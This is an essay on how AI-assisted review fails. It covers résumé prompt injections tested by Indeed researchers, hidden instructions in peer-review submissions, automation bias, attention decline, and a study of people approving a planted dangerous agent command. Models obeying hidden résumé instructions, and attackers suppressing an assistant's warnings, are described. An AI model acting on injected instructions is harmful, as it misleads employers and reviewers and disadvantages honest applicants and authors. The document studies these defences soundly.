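Indeed was considering using language models to label how well a résumé meets an employer's criteria. The labels feed into summaries and explanations of why a candidate matches a job. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Indeed researchers Akdemir and Levy looked at how applicants might manipulate such a system. They print 13 snippets from real résumés in which applicants told an AI to rate them highly. In every case they identified, the applicant had hidden the text from human recruiters. They do not estimate how many résumés contain such text or report that it helped any of these applicants.

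They then ran 1,200 offline experiments, one for each combination of ten of their own manipulative texts, five OpenAI models and 24 task setups. Each experiment used the same 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in total. A manipulation counted as successful if it produced a statistically significant fall in the share of criteria that the model labelled as unsupported by the résumé. The table gives success rates by model.

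| Model | Average over all set-ups | Most vulnerable set-up | Best-defended set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The set-ups differed in where they placed the applicant's text in the model's input, whether they marked it as untrusted, and whether they warned the model about manipulation. Half of them also asked the model to report any manipulation it found. The best combination put the résumé in a separate message, marked it as untrusted, and surrounded it with warnings that it contained an attack. Manipulation then succeeded in 4% of experiments across all five models, and only against gpt-4.1-nano. In set-ups with neither markings nor warnings, manipulation succeeded in 34% to 54% of experiments. Asking the model to report manipulation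 lowered the success rate from 54% to 34% in one unprotected set-up but raised it from 50% to 54% in another.

Akdemir and Levy describe gpt-4.1-mini as improving from an initial 52.1% to zero, but 52.1% is its average over all 24 set-ups, most of which already included some defence. The worst set-up's 100% is a better measure of what a careless developer would risk.

The zeros also need qualifying, because the test could only detect large effects. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If they corrected for all 1,200, and about 34% of criteria started with the "no support" label, as in their full dataset, that share would have had to fall by about 11 percentage points for a manipulation to count as a success. A manipulation that won an applicant one extra criterion in twenty would have counted as a failure, though it could matter in a close contest. The researchers also haven't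 yet measured whether their defences make the labels less accurate for honest applicants.

The experiments stop at the labels. No employer saw them, so the study provides no evidence about interviews or job offers.

### How the two settings differ

| | Peer review | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The author, at the expense of competing authors | The applicant, at the expense of other applicants and the employer |
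| Does the person read the original? | Reviewers are supposed to, but some submit AI-written reviews | Employers can open a résumé, but may rely on a summary or ranking |
| Is an appeal possible? | Authors can usually see their reviews and reply | Applicants rarely see how an AI assessed them |
| How did the manipulation come to light? | Journalists searched public files, and conferences then checked submissions | The company examined résumés on its own site |

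Hidden instructions can't be defended in hiring as a trap for people who break rules against using AI, because an employer who uses AI to sort applications isn't necessarily breaking any promise to the applicants. This defence has also become weaker in peer review. ICML's Policy B allows reviewers to use AI to understand a paper, so a hidden instruction could mislead a reviewer who is following the rules.

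Appeals mostly help people who receive an unfairly bad assessment. At NeurIPS, an author can respond to a hostile review, and the organisers may ask for more reviews. An unfairly good review harms authors whose papers are rejected to make room for the one it praised, but they have nothing to appeal against because their own reviews may be fair. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so outsiders can compare the praise with the paper afterwards. A rejected job applicant has no similar way to examine the successful candidate's résumé or the AI's summary of it.

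People are also less likely to discover hidden instructions in hiring. Résumés are private, so journalists can't search them as they searched the preprints. The public depends on companies such as Indeed to look for manipulation and publish what they find.

ICML may punish authors who did not know about a hidden instruction. Akdemir and Levy, by contrast, would rather make a job applicant's attempt fail than exclude the applicant, who may be desperate for work or may have used a tool that added the text without permission. They consider it unethical for applicants to hide instructions from human readers or to use instructions to impose their own preferences on the system. They see an open request for fair treatment, which recruiters can also read, as comparable to formatting a name so that it reveals less about the applicant's background.

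## Why reviewers adopt an assistant's mistakes

Most experiments on hidden instructions measured only the AI's output, so the evidence on whether people act on a bad report comes from other research. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people respond to automated advice that the researchers know is wrong. Most participants were students, pilots or doctors.

### How automation bias works

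Suppose an assistant recommends that a software maintainer approve a proposed change, saying it only tidies the login page. The maintainer would otherwise have looked for reasons for and against the change, but now has an answer and thinks further reading is unlikely to add much, so opens one file instead of six. If that file contains something odd, such as an unfamiliar network address, the maintainer can more easily assume it is a test server than conclude that the assistant is wrong, and so gives the evidence less weight than they would have without the advice.

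Two kinds of error can follow. In an omission error, the maintainer misses a problem because the assistant did not flag it. In a commission error, the maintainer does something wrong because the assistant advised it. A bad approval is an omission error if the assistant gave no warning, and a commission error if the assistant recommended approval.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account of complacency as the tendency to rely on automated advice, and of automation bias as the tendency to adopt that advice without independent verification. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by the way people divide limited attention. A complacent maintainer may do no damage for months, because checking too little causes harm only when the assistant is wrong.

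*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the advice without consulting easily available evidence, while in the strong form they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. A display that puts the original code next to the summary might help with the weak form but would do little for the strong one. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that people trust too much and need retraining, when several different mechanisms can produce the same error.

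### The flight simulator experiments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

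Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges and events, so the difference must come from having the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although an instrument on the same screen contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 65% has no comparison group, because students without the aid never received the wrong instructions.

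On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A reviewer can therefore believe that an assistant is unreliable and still leave the checking to it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, some worked with a partner, some were told they must verify the aid's messages, and some saw the word "Verify" on every message. None of these measures reduced either kind of error, though the partner also had multiplication problems to solve and so was not a dedicated second checker. Explicit training about omission and commission errors helped a little. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It had no effect on omission errors, which are harder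 to train against because nothing on the screen prompts the person to check.

Professional pilots also made these errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports on simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

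Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If reviewers do the same, a reviewer who has to justify an approval later may sincerely cite evidence they never saw. A written justification would then be poor proof that the reviewer had looked at the evidence.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Most of the later evidence comes from medicine. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed research on automation bias, mainly in software for clinical decisions. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the review's main findings were that incorrect advice leads people into commission errors, and that the size of the effect depends on how the software presents the advice and how much effort the user puts into verifying it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which such errors affected patients' treatment. Software had wrongly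 reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, from heart traces. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

The best-known experiment with supposed AI advice dates from 2023. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

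| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so differences in their skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced readers were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. These percentages are not estimates for a working clinic, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI system and a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would probably soon lose its users' trust.

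A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan came closer to ordinary practice by letting participants choose whether to consult a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

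The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which the second group received sound advice. If that advice did no harm, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases and averaged about 28 points in them. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with any help the first group got from right advice.

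People can adopt an assistant's mistakes even when they see the result of each decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, and the physicians learned each outcome straight after their decision. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

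Because the physicians treated more patients in the first group, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the second. This made the AI's labels look right to anyone who compared the groups without allowing for treatment. A second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed this confusion by making the treatment useless, so that 70% of patients recovered with or without it, whatever their label. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the useless treatment at 67.6 and 47.2.

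A maintainer who opens only the code changes that the assistant flags can fall into the first of these traps. Every harmful change they know about will be one that the assistant flagged, so its record will look perfect even if it missed others, because nobody opens the unflagged changes.

Not every study finds such strong deference. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small pilot, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them than in the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists were classifying skin images, a task they knew well, and could see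 the evidence themselves.

### How much expertise helps

Across the literature, expertise has no consistent effect on how much AI help improves people's performance or on what they do with its advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. Results were mixed in the ten studies that measured what clinicians did with the advice.

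Trusting an assistant less can also lead to errors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI had agreed with it. Seniority is therefore a weak safeguard when reviewers work with an assistant. Senior reviewers are probably better at recognising bad recommendations, as in the mammography experiment, but they may also dismiss some good warnings.

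### Checking an answer that already seems right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It makes automation bias harder to correct, because reviewers may already believe the assistant's answer when they start checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in people overseeing a language model on questions too hard for them to answer alone.

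In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of the four questions.

Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's own 75%. They would have scored higher by accepting its answer every time. Questioning the model also made them more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

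Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones. The time someone spends checking an answer is therefore an unreliable measure of how well they checked it, since they may spend that time collecting support for it.

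In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model, combined the results of several lines of questioning, or did both. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Reviewers couldn't depend on either route with a manipulated assistant, because it could give the same wrong answer every time.

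### What makes people check

The best-supported explanation is that the assistant's output can be hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that clinicians defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They conclude that people are less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verification, whereas explanations often fail to improve decisions. They consider the user's own engagement the most promising target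 for intervention.

These findings are a problem for reviewing assistants. Organisations adopt such assistants because the originals are long, technical or numerous, and this also makes the assistant's reports hard to check. A maintainer can check a one-line summary against a ten-line change in a minute, but not against a change that touches forty files.

A systematic review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that automation bias grows with mental load but also occurs when people have only one task. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is nearly over.

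It is less certain that attitudes towards AI have an influence. In the annotation experiment, people with more favourable views of AI corrected fewer errors. Among the 105 physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither general attitudes towards AI nor the perceived reliability of the AI being tested affected how often they treated patients. These results may not conflict, because the annotation experiment was far larger and could detect smaller effects.

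The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes accountability among the measures that researchers have proposed outside AI, but an experiment with pilots by Mosier and colleagues gives it only limited support. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link after the fact, and it may only mean that conscientious people both feel accountable and check more. An employer can also assign responsibility for an approval much more easily than it can create a feeling of accountability.

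### Is it rational to follow an assistant that is usually right?

People have limited time, and following an aid that is usually right can produce better results than working alone, so it may be unfair to call all this a bias. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the correct first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases. Clinicians were right 95.9% of the time when they changed their minds to agree with the AI, and 31.7% of the time when they rejected its advice.

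Even the 1999 flight simulator experiment supports this objection. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have been worth having as long as it was wrong on fewer than roughly one event in five, assuming that every error mattered equally and that students behaved the same way however often the aid was wrong.

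Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians in their study may have been sensible to defer, since the disease was invented and doctors are trained to follow established classifications. But they argue that the physicians' ratings of the treatment should still have reflected the recoveries they had just seen. That reply is fair. Acting on an assistant's advice can be a good policy while one knows nothing better, but continuing to believe it after seeing contrary evidence needs a different defence.

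The case for deferring can be put as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check reveals the error, $L$ the loss from acting on it and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

In the earlier queue of 1,000 code changes, the assistant passed 892 as harmless, and one of those was harmful, so $p$ is about 0.11%. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches a harmful change half the time, and a harmful change takes ten hours to repair. Each check then saves an average of 20 seconds of repair work, so it is sensible for a maintainer to skip it.

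### When an attacker chooses the errors

An attacker can change every term on the left of that inequality. If an attacker suppresses the assistant's warnings about five planted changes, the maintainer has 897 unflagged changes, six of them harmful. If each harmful change takes ten hours to repair, a check still saves only two minutes and isn't worth making. But people who plant code usually want to do more than break a login page. If each of the five planted changes would take 1,000 hours to repair, a check saves nearly three hours on average. It would save about 17 minutes even if the attacker had disguised the changes so well that a check found only one in 20.

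The maintainer can't see any of this from experience, because their past record with the assistant shows how often it made ordinary mistakes and stays excellent until the attack succeeds. The argument that relying on the assistant is rational therefore holds for errors that fall more or less at random, but fails when the wrong recommendations are concentrated on the items where someone gains most from a wrong decision.

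The experiments are closer to this situation than studies of natural errors, because the researchers planted the mistakes. They show that trained people will adopt a planted error even when they have what they need to detect it, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The advice was wrong on 12% of events in the flight simulator, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. An attacker who needs only one approval can leave the assistant correct everywhere else, and people are least likely to catch an error when the assistant is otherwise correct.

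Attackers can also choose which way the assistant errs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and someone submitting malicious code wants that verdict. The gauges in the flight simulator were always right, but someone who submits a manuscript or code change also writes much of the evidence a reviewer would use to check the assistant.

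Attackers have less freedom than experimenters in one respect. A researcher can attach a wrong label to any mammogram, but an attacker has to put the harmful code somewhere in the file, and a maintainer who reads the file may recognise it. The study of compromised AI agents by Li, Dai and colleagues comes closest to testing how people respond to hostile advice, but its participants had no duty to check the agent.

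## How attention fails when problems are rare and approvals are routine

Even a maintainer who distrusts the assistant and intends to check its work has to keep paying attention while finding almost no problems. People detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor for them (the vigilance decrement). They also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even with unlimited time to check each item (the prevalence effect). And they respond less to a prompt the more often they have seen it (habituation). Any of the three can lead a maintainer to approve a harmful change, and the approval log won't show which one did. A break can restore attention after a long watch, but harmful changes will still be rare, so the prevalence effect will remain.

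### Ability and reluctance

A reviewer can miss a harmful change because it looked harmless. They can also miss it because it looked slightly odd and they decided not to make a fuss. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. It assumes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion, that harmful items arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant they are to flag anything. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

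$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. A positive $c$ means the reviewer leans towards letting things pass.

At $c = 0$, a reviewer with $d' = 2$ catches 84% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. At $c = 1$, the same reviewer catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.3%. Their ability is the same in both cases, since $1 - (-1)$ and $0 - (-2)$ both equal 2, but they are more reluctant to flag at $c = 1$ and so miss half the harmful changes instead of about a sixth.

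The table applies this to the queue of 1,000 code changes, 10 of them harmful, assuming the same reviewer read all 1,000 without an assistant.

| Criterion $c$ | Harmful changes caught | Harmless changes flagged | Mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 of 10 | 157 | 159 |
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 23 | 28 |
| 2.3 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A reviewer who simply wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would choose the last row and catch one harmful change in ten. More generally, if $q$ is the prevalence and one miss is as bad as $k$ false alarms, the best criterion is

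$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-q}{q\,k}.$$

At a prevalence of 1%, the neutral setting $c = 0$ is right only when a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. Missing a change that steals passwords may well be that bad. But a false alarm gets the maintainer into an argument with an offended contributor the same afternoon, while the maintainer may never hear about a miss.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his laboratory task, the Clock Test, and the results he published in 1948. People spent two hours watching a clock hand move in regular steps and reporting its occasional double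 jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A policy that tells reviewers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help with this problem.

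Researchers began applying signal detection theory to monitoring tasks in the early 1960s, and have argued ever since about whether monitors become less able to detect signals or more reluctant to report them. False alarms usually fall along with detections, which points to reluctance. One explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. But a 1995 meta-analysis found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

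That finding may be an artifact of how $d'$ is calculated. Monitors raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. If they become more reluctant to report problems, they catch fewer of them while their false alarm rate stays near zero, so $d'$ falls even if their ability to tell problems from normal events hasn't changed. Looking away or daydreaming can also distort the measure. A 2021 experiment that used a different method found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance and more lapses of attention. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) reports that later studies with the same method confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses.

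Researchers also disagree about why attention declines. One explanation, called boredom or underload, is that monitoring is so monotonous that the mind drifts to other things. The other, called effort or overload, is that sustained attention is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* describes 20 years of debate between the two.

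*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* sets out the different predictions the accounts make. If effort causes the decline, giving people more to do at once should steepen it. Some experiments found this, and lack of sleep made the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which performance fell further when a task drew on both spatial and verbal memory than when it drew on one. If boredom causes the decline, an easier task should make people more absent-minded. In support of this, people who reported more mindless responding did worse at a task with rare targets, and other studies linked stray thoughts to lapses.

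Early versions of the boredom account had trouble explaining why people find monitoring tiring and stressful, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out. Newer versions based on mind wandering explain this better. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several causes often operate together. This seems true of reviewing, which becomes more strenuous when an assistant passes on only the difficult cases and duller when it asks the reviewer to glance at a long column of green ticks.

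It is doubtful how much of this applies to documents. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a suspicious line of code stays visible. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. On that evidence, the vigilance decrement is a much greater risk for an engineer watching an AI agent's actions scroll past than for an editor reading a manuscript.

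### When problems are rare

The editor is still exposed to the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that cutting the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%.

Wolfe's later work explains this with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and are more likely to stop looking early. A maintainer who behaved the same way would dismiss an odd line that would have worried them in a suspicious batch, and would close the file sooner.

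*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The worked example has the same pattern, with a lower catch rate but unchanged ability. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

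The real effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can mean that journals didn't publish weak results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of code or papers seldom get such immediate feedback, so these experiments may overstate how reluctant they become to report a problem.

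Some classification experiments found the reverse. When people sorted items one at a time without feedback, and one category became rare, they began to count milder cases as members of it. Judging whether a paragraph is misleading may be more like that task than like searching for a shape on a screen. I expect the prevalence effect to be strongest when reviewers look for something specific, such as a hidden instruction or an unfamiliar network address, and less predictable when they judge quality.

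Reluctance to flag targets may not fully explain misses in visual search either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, many misses come from people who were hardly looking, and lowering the threshold for flagging would do little to prevent those misses.

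Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence from real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital practice's normal workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, at a prevalence of 50%.

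The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but the difference could be chance.

With these rates, the formulas give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so readers were clearly more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. But $d'$ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 cancers, but they suggest that rarity does not explain the entire gap. The settings also differed in other ways, since the clinic's readers were doing their ordinary job while the laboratory's readers knew that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues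 argue that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They add that the ideal experiment, in which half of a clinic's patients have cancer, is impossible because radiologists would notice at once.

Detection can fall much further when a target is rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, and found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, harmful code changes may make up 1% of a review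 queue while any one trick turns up once in several years.

A good assistant leaves few harmful changes among those it doesn't flag. In the queue of 1,000 changes, one in 12 flagged changes was harmful, compared with one in 892 unflagged changes (0.11%). A conscientious maintainer who opens unflagged files is therefore looking for something as rare as the items that players usually missed. The comparison is loose, since a game isn't a code review, but it suggests that maintainers will miss a larger share of the harmful changes when they spot-check unflagged files than when they review flagged ones.

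The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn and lists airport security officers and drivers among the people it affects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Slowing people's responses did not improve detection of rare targets, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also raised false alarms, as would be expected if they made people more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one.

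### The same prompt, again and again

Habituation depends on repetition. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces a comparison from 1970 in which the brain's response to a sound and people's detection of visual signals both weakened as stimuli came closer together. The data came from separate experiments on different senses, so the comparison is only suggestive. But approval prompts are also repetitive. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, may request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each request appears in the same box and is dismissed with the same key.

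Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic infers that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly. Most of the commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a 3% rejection rate might even exceed the share that are dangerous. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught mistake either, because users may just want something different. But the 39% rejection rate for plans does show that these users are willing to say no when the question is about something they care about.

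Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they show that many users have chosen to avoid some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all prompts.

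### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested whether people catch a dangerous command. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a dedicated test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The research company recorded each tester's answer.

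Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, a classifier that reviews each of the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Its performance did not change with the length of the session. Of the 116 commands it missed, testers had stopped six and approved the other 110.

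The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect habituation or ordinary tiredness, since the number of prompts and the time spent working rise together. It could also reflect differences between testers. Someone who approves without reading gets through prompts faster, so the people who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts may have been careless from the start. The decline accounts for little of the overall failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, the group would still have missed 83% of the commands instead of 86.4%. Testers missed most of the commands even early in the session, perhaps because they did not expect danger or already had a habit of clicking through prompts.

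The testers had some excuse, because the code was not theirs, the workspace was built for a study, and they could reasonably assume that nothing there could do lasting damage. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. Li, Dai and colleagues gave people a compromised AI agent, and they rarely noticed the attack either, but nobody had told them to look for one.

Each person saw one dangerous command, which kept the test realistic, since a second would have revealed that it was a test. With only one command per person, the study could not measure how individuals differ or whether people learn from missing one. The company also tested each person only once, so the results do not show whether attention recovers overnight or keeps declining over months of use.

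A more serious gap is the lack of a false alarm rate for Anthropic's testers. Without $F$, we can't tell whether they struggled to recognise dangerous prompts or were reluctant to refuse them. If they wrongly refused 3% of harmless prompts, catching 13.6% of dangerous ones would imply a $d'$ of about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused only one harmless prompt in a thousand, $d'$ would be about 2, the same as the reviewer in the worked example, with an extreme criterion of about 2.1. People may need clearer prompts or better training in the first case, while in the second they can already recognise danger fairly well but have stopped acting on it.

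The comparison with auto mode also lacks a false alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, so it evidently doesn't block everything, but that figure doesn't show how often it blocks harmless commands.

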